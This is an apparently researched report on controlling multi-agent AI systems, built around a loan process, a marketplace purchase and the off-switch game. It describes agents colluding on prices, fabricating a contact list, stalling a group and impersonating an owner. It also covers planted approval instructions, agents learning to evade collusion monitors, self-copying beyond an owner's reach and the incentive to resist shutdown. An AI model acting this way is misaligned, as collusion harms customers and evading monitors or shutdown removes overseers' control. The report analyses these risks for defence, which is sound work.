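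This definition counts any influence as interference, whether or not anyone authorised it. It also assumes a machine that always responds the same way to the same actions. Language models can respond differently each time, so a definition for agents has to compare the probabilities of B's possible outputs with and without A's actions.

The loan process fails the test. Without the collector's actions, the assessor would receive no income figure and would produce a different result. The bank wants the assessor to depend on the collector in this way. Only agents that make no use of one another's work could pass.

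*A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) addresses the same problem in aircraft, where several programs share one computer and must exchange data without disturbing one another. It compares the shared computer with a system in which each program has its own computer. Sharing is acceptable if everything the programs do on the shared computer could also have happened on separate ones. By this standard, the collector may send the assessor a figure but may not overwrite its files.

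### Stating which influences are allowed

Some influence between agents is necessary, so the bank has to specify which influence it allows. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes a way to do this with a diagram in which an arrow from one party to another means that information may flow directly from the first to the second. In an encryption device, for instance, the text of a message may reach the public network only through the part that encrypts it. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the private side to that part and another from that part to the public side, but none directly from the private side to the public side.

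In the loan process, the arrows run from collector to assessor and from assessor to approver, so the collector may affect the approver only through the assessor's actions. The deletion test changes accordingly. When the bank checks the approver, it deletes only those collector actions that no later assessor action could have passed on.

The bank could then set these limits:

| Agent | May read | May write | Permitted content |
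|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | One application and its payslips | Income record, for the assessor | Application number, monthly income, payslip page, "clear" or "unclear" |
| Assessor | Income record and lending rules | Assessment, for the approver | "Pass", "fail" or "unclear" for each rule |
| Approver | Assessment | Decision file | "Approve", "refuse" or "refer to a loan officer" |

Suppose the collector adds the words "approve this application" to its income record. The record has no field for them, so the software rejects the record. The collector also can't write to the approver directly.

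Suppose the collector misreads a monthly income of 2,400 as 4,200. The record has the right form and comes from the right sender, so the assessor passes the applicant and the approver approves the loan. This is a spreading error rather than interference, and limits on who may write to whom will not catch it. Rushby makes a similar point about the encryption device, where deciding what the middle part must do is a separate problem from drawing the arrows that show which parts may communicate.

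### Separate permissions and workspaces

Permissions can stop one agent from tampering directly with another's files or programs. The usual principle is least privilege, giving each agent only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this at several levels. An organisation can control which tools an agent sees, at which steps it may use them, what it may use them on, how much data they return and how much authority the agent may hand to another. The collector's tool for opening documents, for example, would work only on the current application.

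Few organisations come close to granting only the permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of their permissions. Agents also often use more powerful tools than they need; in 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. Software outside the agent therefore has to enforce the limits.

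Permissions can also go out of date during a long task. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority each time an agent delegates work, and rechecking it at every sensitive action instead of only at the start. This would prevent the confused deputy problem, because an agent's request would no longer count as proof that anyone had authorised it. They also recommend that stopping an orchestrator should stop the agents it started, and that every agent should have a time limit in case some keep running.

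*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues for examining all agents' permissions together before deployment, since they can combine in ways nobody intended. Making the lending rules read-only for the assessor achieves little if the collector can edit the same file. Adding an agent doesn't always divide power either. *AuthorityLens* (2026) points out that the new agent may just hold authority that another agent already has. A second approver makes the bank safer only if both must agree. If either can approve a loan alone, two agents could now approve one wrongly.

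Tight permissions sometimes block legitimate work, and someone has to handle the resulting requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these refusals and delays alongside the attacks prevented, but says the field has no agreed way to do so. Separate workspaces also postpone some conflicts until agents merge their changes, as happened with Anthropic's game-building swarms. The case for tight permissions is still strong, because an agent without permission to cancel another agent's job can't cancel it, however its model behaves.

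### Messages in fixed formats

A fixed message format limits what one agent can add to another's history. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request were a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would find them empty and ask for the missing details.

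The story is invented, but the problem is common. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification, accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. Fixed formats might prevent some of these failures, but the study does not show how many.

Formats also protect against planted instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design in which one model reads untrusted text and a second model, which plans the actions, receives only restricted outputs from the first. The bank's collector acts as the first model. The applicant supplies the payslip, which could contain any text, but the assessor receives only a number, a page reference and a word from a short list.

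The format loses detail. A single monthly figure describes a seasonal worker's income badly, and a sentence of explanation might prevent a wrong refusal. Allowing free-text remarks would bring back the problem that the format solves, so it is better for the collector to mark such cases "unclear" and have a person look at them. If the collector does this often, using agents saves much less time.

### Verified senders and sources

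In a test by Shapira and colleagues, someone impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash. Software can prevent this kind of impersonation by attaching the sender's identity to each message, so that neither the sender nor the receiver has to decide who the message is from. Reid and colleagues say each running agent needs its own identity, because otherwise nobody can tell which of ten identical copies did something.

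An agent can know who sent a message without knowing where its information came from. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A note of who had created the file, and from what, would have distinguished it from a genuine record.

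Information-flow control makes such notes enforceable. Software labels each piece of data, passes the label on to whatever an agent produces after reading it, and checks the label before the agent acts. Labels can mark data as confidential or untrustworthy. For untrustworthy data, *Flowsh* (2026) allows an agent to take an action only if its decision rests entirely on trusted sources. *SPA* (2026) similarly bars untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted inputs.

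Applied literally, this would stop the bank from lending at all. The payslip is untrusted because it comes from the applicant, so the income record is untrusted too, and so are the assessment and the decision. Security researchers call this spread "label creep".

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured label creep in simulations without language models. Agents divided up tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. Once an agent had seen such data, everything it did afterwards was labelled sensitive. The paper measured the share of calls with this label, because a strict system might block them.

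With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing all messages through an orchestrator labelled about 5 percentage points more calls than direct links, because the orchestrator picked up labels from every agent and passed them on. Arranging the agents in a ring added about 3 points. Spreading the work over more agents reduced this label creep, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these arrangements prevented label creep completely, so a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

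In the loan process, an ordinary program could do this by comparing the income record with the employer's payroll data and marking the record as trusted if they match. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another way to keep the rules workable, in which the software restricts a subordinate agent's tools only after the agent reads untrusted data. The collector could search freely for the right folder, but after opening a payslip it could only submit its income record.

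### Independent readings and mixed models

None of these checks catches the misread income if the bank has no payroll data to compare it with. A second agent could read the payslip without seeing the first agent's figure, and the software could compare the two figures. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents in any group that votes also answer before they can influence one another, and suggest varying the order in which they contribute to any later discussion.

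The benefit depends on how often the readers make mistakes together. Suppose each misreads 5% of payslips. If *p* is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the two readers' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of applications. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found between nine models on a different task, both would be wrong on 2.1%. The second reading would then catch more than half of the first reader's mistakes, and the two would disagree on about 5.8% of applications, each of which needs another look. The comparison also catches cases where both are wrong but give different figures, so the benefit is slightly larger than these numbers suggest. This check requires a second reading of every payslip.

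Using a different model for the second reading should lower the correlation, though perhaps not by much. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In AI Village, the belief in the contact list spread even though the models came from more than one company. Mixing models makes it less likely that one misleading document or message will affect every agent in the same way, but it leaves every route of interference open. It also gives the bank more models to test and maintain, and the weakest may bring down the results.

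### When one agent holds up the group

An agent can also interfere by delaying the others. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested this by asking a professor's agent and the agents of several teaching assistants to find a time for a 30-minute staff meeting in a week when few times suited everyone. In one setting all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in the other the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each setting had ten runs. The agents served different people, but none of the failures depended on that.

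When every agent was honest and could post to a shared group chat, groups with three teaching assistants agreed on a time in 90% of runs, with either GPT-5.4 or Opus in charge. Replacing one honest agent with one that replied promptly but always had an excuse cut the success rate to 0% with GPT-5.4 and 30% with Opus. GPT-5.4 often booked a meeting with whoever was available, then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. Opus often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead.

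Each excuse sounded reasonable, so a filter for suspicious messages would probably not have helped. Chugh and colleagues attribute the failure to the instructions, which did not say how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. In the successful runs, the professor's agent made a booking within the week and only then asked the professor about postponing.

The same experiments show that a leader needs to combine information from its separate conversations. The professor's agent usually led by coordinating the others. With seven honest teaching assistants and private messages, the Opus version failed every time when it kept each conversation in a separate history, because it could not combine the replies. It succeeded in 90% of runs when it kept all the conversations in one history. But in a related test with one-to-one meetings, the shared history led it to send students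 updates about meetings that didn't concern them. Xie and colleagues also found that an error that starts with an orchestrator can reach the whole group. Paliskara and colleagues had more success with leaders when agents shared a token budget than when they placed a group order, so whether a leader helps depends on the task.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software that handles an agent's dealings with other agents. It would verify identities, put messages in order, reject invalid ones and keep records for later investigation. It would also apply agreed procedures, such as who speaks next, how many must agree and when to stop. A stopping rule would save many messages. GPT-5.4 agents took 162 messages on average to arrange a meeting between a professor and just one student, partly because they kept exchanging pleasantries after the booking. However, making agents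 take turns would slow them down, and the experiments measured the problem without testing the harness.

The bank's assessor could cause a similar delay by repeatedly asking for a clearer payslip. Limiting it to, say, two requests before the application goes to a loan officer would end the delay without anyone having to decide whether the agent was faulty or just cautious.

### Judging whole sequences of actions

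Most permissions apply to one action at a time, but actions that are harmless alone can be harmful in sequence. An agent may have good reason to read a customer database and to send email, but if it reads the database and then emails someone outside the company, it could leak customer data.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose rules based on an agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Their main example of a problem between agents is set in a financial firm that must separate its advisers, who know about pending deals, from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents have stayed within their permissions, but together they may have breached that separation.

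Each rule is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ),

which returns a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that the next action would break the rule. (Here π stands for a rule, not for the model that picks an action, as it did earlier.) *A* is the agent's identity and registered purpose, *P* is its path, *s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all agents, such as which have read deal data. The software calculates every rule's result before the action runs and combines them:

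*v* = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − πⱼ).

If one rule returns 0.2 and another 0.5, then *v* = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Depending on *v*, the software can allow the action, block it, require another step first or ask a person.

For the loan process, a rule could block any approval unless the shared record contains a sourced income figure, a second reading that matches it and an assessment by a different agent. An instruction to approve the loan would then have no effect if any of these were missing. A false income could still be accepted if both readers made the same mistake.

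Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary permissions as a simple case of this scheme, in which the rule depends only on who is acting and the type of action. Instructions in an agent's prompt, by contrast, make a bad action less likely but can't prevent it, because they work only if the model follows them. They can still be worth having, like the warning against self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested.

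The formula for *v* gives the chance of at least one violation only if the rules fail independently, and two rules about the same leak would count it twice. Some of the results also aren't really probabilities. One example rule divides the sensitivity of the data an agent has read by the highest possible sensitivity, which ranks risks usefully but doesn't measure them. Kaptein and colleagues also suggest that organisations set an overall limit on risk, using the value of *v* at the last step of each task. The rules would then have to carry earlier violations forward, or a task that went wrong in the middle and ended harmlessly would count as safe.

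The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment has yet shown how well it works. Kaptein and colleagues expect the checks to take little time compared with running the model, because most rules need only a few stored facts, such as whether a person has given approval. Writing the rules and labelling the data would probably take more work. The software must also receive details of every action before it happens. A company that buys an agent as a service may receive only a log afterwards, so it can detect violations but not prevent them.

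### Testing the whole system

Because groups can misbehave even when their members pass every test, the bank has to test all its agents and controls together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier guide from the Gradient Institute, recommend four stages:

1. Simulations put the real agents in a simplified, artificial environment.
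2. Sandbox tests use realistic conditions but keep the system isolated from the outside world.
3. A pilot handles a limited number of real cases with extra human supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

The possible harm grows with each stage, so the bank should move on only when the new results agree with the earlier ones, and investigate if they don't.

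Deliberately introducing faults reveals more than waiting for them to occur. A failure that affects one application in a thousand has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 test runs. The 2025 guide therefore suggests inserting a malfunctioning agent, and the 2026 study by Reid and colleagues adds corrupted messages, delays, contradictory results and agents that don't respond. The bank could replace its collector with a program that reports false incomes at a known rate, and count how many lead to wrong approvals. It could also stop the assessor from responding and check that the application reaches a loan officer.

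The deletion test from 1982 also becomes practical here. The bank can process the same applications with and without an approval instruction in the collector's output, and compare the approval rates. These should be the same apart from random variation, so each version needs many runs.

Because a simulation only approximates real use, the 2025 guide suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less realistic the simulation is. If 1% of simulated applications go wrong and the factor is 5, the bank should plan for 5%. This is a sensible guard against optimism, but there is no established method for choosing the factor, so the result depends on judgement.

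Even careful tests can fail to detect other problems. A short simulation can miss changes that develop as agents adapt to one another, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination failures that appear once the supervision ends. Rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool in effect creates a different agent, so the bank would have to repeat its tests after each change.

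The guide also recommends comparing the group with a single agent on the same work. Reid and colleagues (2026) go further and advise organisations to consider whether the task needs an autonomous agent at all. If a fixed sequence of model calls can process loan applications equally well, the bank can remove most of the links between its agents instead of controlling them.

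## Who sets the rules when agents belong to different owners?

The bank can restrict, test or remove every agent in its loan process because it owns them all. It loses that power when one of them deals with somebody else's agent, such as an employer's agent that confirms an applicant's income. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents:

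- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations govern their own agents and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from an intermediary such as a marketplace.
- **Open environments:** no authority covers the whole, and an agent may not know who owns the agents it meets.

An organisation moves between tiers when it changes where it uses its agents, regardless of how capable they are. Federated governance already works in other fields. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a shared framework.

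### A purchase under common rules

Reid and colleagues illustrate federated governance with a hypothetical purchase. A company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers, each of which has a selling agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, and the negotiation takes several days. Partway through, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. But the agent checked the limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above $10,000.

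If one company owned both agents, it could cancel the order. With separate owners, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, because the supplier may already have shipped the servers or hired subcontractors.

The buyer could have prevented the mistake by making its agent recheck the limit before committing, or by requiring a person to approve large purchases. The marketplace could also make both agents confirm the terms in a fixed form and allow a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final. This would slow trade, and a buyer can't impose a cooling-off period alone.

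Two agents can also fill in the same form and mean different things by it. The buyer might take "delivery" to include installation, while the seller means arrival at the loading dock. The marketplace's agreement can define such terms. It can also set standards of conduct, since a selling agent might lie about rival bids, or deal honestly on small orders and then cheat on a large one. If the companies later disagree about what happened, each will have only a log of its own agent's actions. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log to which each company adds signed records. A signature proves that a company vouched for a record, but not that the record is true.

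Some failures are visible only to the marketplace's operator. Suppose thousands of buying agents move to a supplier that has just cut its price. That supplier raises its price in response to the surge in demand, and the agents all move to the next one. Every agent is working as intended, but prices keep swinging. The operator can dampen the swings by delaying transactions or pausing trade automatically, as stock exchanges do. It can also require companies to test their agents together beforehand, since no company can accurately simulate the others' agents.

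### The same purchase with no common authority

Now suppose that the purchasing agent finds its supplier on the open web. The buyer keeps all its controls over its own agent but loses everything that the marketplace provided:

| Problem | In the marketplace | On the open web |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends | The buyer can withdraw during a cooling-off period | The buyer has to stop the deal in advance |
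| "Delivery" is ambiguous | The agreement defines it | The agent can ask, or decline to trade |
| The companies' records conflict | A shared log helps to settle the dispute | Each company has only its own log |
| The seller may be a fraud | The marketplace can check sellers and expel them | The buyer relies on voluntary credentials, if the seller has any |

The buyer's agent might look up the seller's reputation, but a seller can fake one by registering many identities that vouch for one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If ten real customers rated a seller 2 stars out of 5 on average, and the seller adds 5-star ratings from 90 false identities, the average rises to 4.7. A reputation system could discount the false ratings if every identity led back to a verified person or company, but nobody has the authority to require that in an open environment.

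Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, that could identify only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Running many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but it makes the number of agents that endorse a seller a poor measure of how many people have dealt with it.

One way an organisation can respond is to restrict what its agent can do, for example by letting it collect quotes but not buy anything, and by treating whatever a seller sends as untrusted. This is safer, but it makes the agent much less useful.

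The alternative is to let the agent act freely but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and to check this through shared registries. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities operate side by side. However, other agents may be able to manipulate the registries, and voluntary standards bind only those who adopt them. If an agent learned to copy itself and rent its own computing power, its owner might be unable to stop every copy, and no authority could do so either. Reid and colleagues describe this as a possibility and do not predict that it will happen.

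### When sellers' agents set the prices

Overspending and fraud harm at least one of the companies in a deal. But customers bear the cost of price collusion, so the companies best placed to stop it have little reason to do so.

Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which several firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. In theory, the firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Between three and eight agents played, all paying the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

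Anthropic also removed all direct communication between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching is weaker evidence than an agreed price floor, because competing sellers of an identical product would also end up at the same price, though that price would be close to cost.

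*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which agents built on language models also kept prices high without talking to each other. Small, harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose.

A short calculation shows why visible prices can be enough. Suppose *n* sellers keep the price high and share a total profit of Π in every round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes almost all of Π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. If a seller values profit in the next round at a fraction δ of profit now, keeping the price high pays when

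(Π/*n*) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π,  or  δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

δ must be at least 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. More sellers make collusion harder, but they can still sustain it if they care enough about future profit. They don't need to send messages, because each can see when another cuts its price. Real agents don't necessarily reason this way, and the calculation assumes the game has no known last round.

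Copies of one model don't always sustain cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

In a marketplace, the operator can require sellers to monitor their agents' messages and written reasoning and to share the results. It can also look for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to produce reasoning that passes such checks, since this could teach them to collude in ways that monitors can't detect. The open web has no operator to take these measures.

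### Borrowing the rules against cartels

Governments have long experience with human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how five kinds of measure against human collusion could apply to AI agents. For agents built on language models, these measures are mostly untested proposals.

Sanctions deter collusion by making it unprofitable. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. A platform could sanction an agent by lowering its score, removing some of its tools or banning it. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, collusion between simple learning algorithms fell almost to zero when the penalty for charging more than the market average was large enough. Such a penalty would also fall on an honest seller that charges more because its costs are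 higher.

A banned agent, however, can return as a slightly altered copy. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces "Model A" with "Model A.1", in which only 1% of the parameters have changed. If *G* is the gain from collusion, *p* the chance of detection, *k* the chance that the penalty still reaches the offender and *F* the size of the penalty, then deterrence requires

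*pkF* > *G*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, the penalty must exceed five times the gain. If half of all offenders escape by redeploying their agents, it must exceed ten times the gain.

A company is harder to replace than a copy of a program, which is a strong reason to penalise the owner instead of the agent. Idowu and colleagues worry that it would be unfair to punish a company for behaviour that it did not program and that investigators can't trace to any particular choice. That objection is weaker if the company only has to give up the extra profit.

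Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck manufacturer MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar rule for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee. It guarantees revenue to the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. If the rule works as intended, every agent rushes to cut its price and the platform never has to pay the guarantee.

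Agents might abuse such a scheme by filing false reports, or by taking turns to collude and confess. An agent that colludes without an internal representation of doing so cannot confess to it. Leniency also depends on the threat of later punishment, which does little to deter an agent that its owner can reset. And if copies of one model all act at the same moment, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma, it may be unclear which one confessed first.

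Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because software can record every message, price and tool call. Idowu and colleagues propose separate overseer agents with no stake in the trade, backed by random audits. But the records are hard to interpret. Copies of one model may choose the same price only because they are copies, so identical behaviour isn't proof of coordination. An auditor could block some of the communication and rerun the episode to see whether the pattern persists. However, if agents can collude just by watching prices, a pattern that persists doesn't rule out collusion.

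Changing a market's design can make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a seller can undercut its partners before they notice. In one case, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises, which they had used to signal to one another. A platform for agents could delay information about rivals' prices, bring in new sellers, mix different models or hide sellers' identities from one another. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that agents based on language models collude less when there are more of them and their algorithms are more varied.

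Customers still need to compare prices, so a shop can't keep its prices secret for long. Anonymity also conflicts with sanctions and reputation, which require a lasting identity. The platform could reconcile them by identifying every seller but hiding the sellers' identities from one another's agents.

The last group of measures, governance, includes documenting how each agent works, keeping the people who run agents away from the controls that detect collusion, introducing agents in stages and giving people a way to shut them down. In human tenders, bidders may have to certify that they did not consult their competitors. Documentation loses its value if a company later changes its agent, so the rules would have to cover each new version. People cannot review millions of transactions a day. Automated systems can, but agents may learn what those systems fail to detect.

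### Who should hold the power?

Most of these measures require a way to tell who an agent belongs to and what it has done before. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) proposes building public infrastructure for this, with registries, unique identifiers and central reporting of incidents. It compares agents with ships, which broadcast their identity, position and speed so that others can avoid them. The analogy is useful but incomplete, because agents, unlike ships, can be copied quickly and in large numbers.

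Reid and colleagues say the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. The nearest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for secure connections and has become almost universal. Withdrawing a credential is harder, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly help, but they suit agents doing short tasks better than agents that run for months.

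According to Reid and colleagues, a reputation system would have to do more than identify agents. It would also have to reward people and agents for reporting bad experiences, because language models that summarise reports about other agents give praise too much weight. They found no working system that both rewarded such reports and resisted false identities. Regulators cannot build all of this alone, and *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a 2024 summary of discussions by the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects private companies to play a large part.

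Private companies can move faster because they can already issue identities to agents on their own platforms, set terms and suspend offenders. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which began operating in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. But a platform has no reason to issue identities to agents it doesn't control, and platforms may adopt incompatible standards. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may also be slow to act against high prices.

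Baronchelli expects this to be the likely outcome, with a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly and nobody to settle disputes between them. He identifies three problems that such platforms would leave open:

- A person can authorise every deal an agent makes, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals.
- Some people have better agents than others.
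- Agents can drive a market out of control faster than anyone can watch. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs, each tracking the other, pushed a biology book to more than $23 million.

The evidence for unequal representation comes from Project Deal, in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller's agent and $38 when the weaker Haiku 4.5 was. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as the others did. In Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026), agents exchanged books on people's behalf, and the model again mattered more to negotiation outcomes than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners' tastes, so better models alone would not have fixed it.

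Baronchelli proposes dividing the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. In the server purchase, for example, one body could register agents, another could run the marketplace and a third could hear disputes. Each could then check the others, and a buyer could take a complaint about the marketplace to a separate body. Baronchelli judges an arrangement by whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm. But dividing the powers can leave some responsibilities assigned to no institution, especially when the institutions are in different countries.

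Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, are more concerned with the conditions under which agents compete. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the only catch. If nobody penalises those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. In the same way, a seller's agent that refuses to collude or deceive may lose business to agents that are willing to. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but they argue for investing as seriously in the agents' shared environment, so that it can withstand bad agents.

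This is persuasive for price-setting, where Anthropic's agents were doing what they were asked to do. It is less clear who should shape the environment. Bariach and Law draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wanted people to escape disorder by giving up some freedoms to a single sovereign. Baronchelli also starts from Hobbes but rejects that solution. A single authority could act quickly against a cartel, but its mistakes would affect everyone, with nobody to appeal to.

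In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suggest limiting how far the agents' economy can affect the human one. They classify "sandbox economies" by whether people designed them on purpose or they emerged by themselves, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily effects pass between them and the rest of the economy. They expect the present course to lead to a vast, highly permeable economy that nobody planned. A deliberate design could use auctions to share out resources fairly, or set up "mission economies" in which agents work towards a collective goal.

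A boundary would help most where agents trade something that can stay inside it, such as computing time. If prices spiral there, the operator can stop trading before anyone outside loses money. The server purchase can't stay inside, because the buyer needs real servers and the supplier wants real payment. Any exchange with the outside that makes the economy useful can also spread failures, so the operator would have to control those exchanges, for instance with a daily limit on payments.

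These proposals are largely compatible. All of them would work better with reliable identities, and a bounded market could still have an independent body to hear disputes. They differ mainly on how much power one organisation should hold. The case for dividing power over price-setting is strong, because customers can't rely on either the sellers or a marketplace that profits from their sales to protect them.

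### What binds anyone in December 2026?

Official work on how agents should deal with one another has begun, but most of it is voluntary. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents' security, identity and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury listed March and April deadlines for contributing to it. NIST has since published blog posts on agent identity, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but these are not standards that companies have to meet.

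NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their operator's limits. The guidance covers multi-agent systems and recommends coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an incident by the operator's own policies and controls, so collusion between agents that broke none of them would probably not count as an incident.

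Singapore and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia and the United States, have also issued guidance on agents. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance on governing single agents, which is necessary but doesn't settle what obligations two companies' agents have to each other.

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges the risks of interaction between agents, and Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz call it the first governance framework to do so. The code is voluntary, but it sets out ways to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Its duties apply to the companies that provide the models, not to every business that sends an agent to a marketplace.

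Ordinary law still applies to the owners. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices but allows them to match prices they can see. The price floors that Anthropic's agents agreed on in private look like a cartel, while the matched prices would be much harder to prosecute. Reid and colleagues note that many general legal principles have yet to be applied to what agents do. Courts may have to decide whether an agreement between two programs counts as an agreement between their owners.

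It is similarly unclear whether the server purchase binds the buyer. An agent that acts within its authority normally binds its owner, but here the agent's authority had changed and neither the agent nor the seller had been informed. In the marketplace, both companies have accepted terms that can settle the question. On the open web, the buyer would have to find out who owns the selling agent before it could make a claim.

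## Can people keep control when groups of agents make consequential decisions?

Someone who is refused a loan or a medical appointment by a group of agents usually didn't choose to use them, unlike a company that loses money on a server purchase made by its agent. Control over such a refusal can mean that a person can stop the group, that a person can correct the decision, or that somebody has to answer for it afterwards. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If a bank switches its agents off, the refusals they have already issued still stand until someone reverses them, and a customer may win compensation from a company that could not have stopped its agents in time.

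### Why an agent might accept an off switch

An agent with a goal seems to have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it has stopped. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game, which shows when an agent does better by deferring to a person. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) restates the game and extends it to groups.

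In the original game, an agent considers an action worth *u* to a person. The agent's goal is to maximize the value to the person, but it doesn't know *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait. If it waits, the person, who knows *u*, either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. In general,

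E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

so an agent that expects the person to choose correctly never loses by waiting, and it gains if it can't tell whether the action would help or harm. An agent that prefers to wait is corrigible in the sense of this game.

People make mistakes, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that the person allows the action with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person allows an action worth 1 in 73% of cases and an action worth −1 in 27%. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

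|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent therefore defers to the person when it is unsure about the action and thinks the person is reliable. When it is confident in its own judgement or doubts the person's, it acts without asking, or switches itself off if it expects the action to cause harm.

### Why two such agents might not wait

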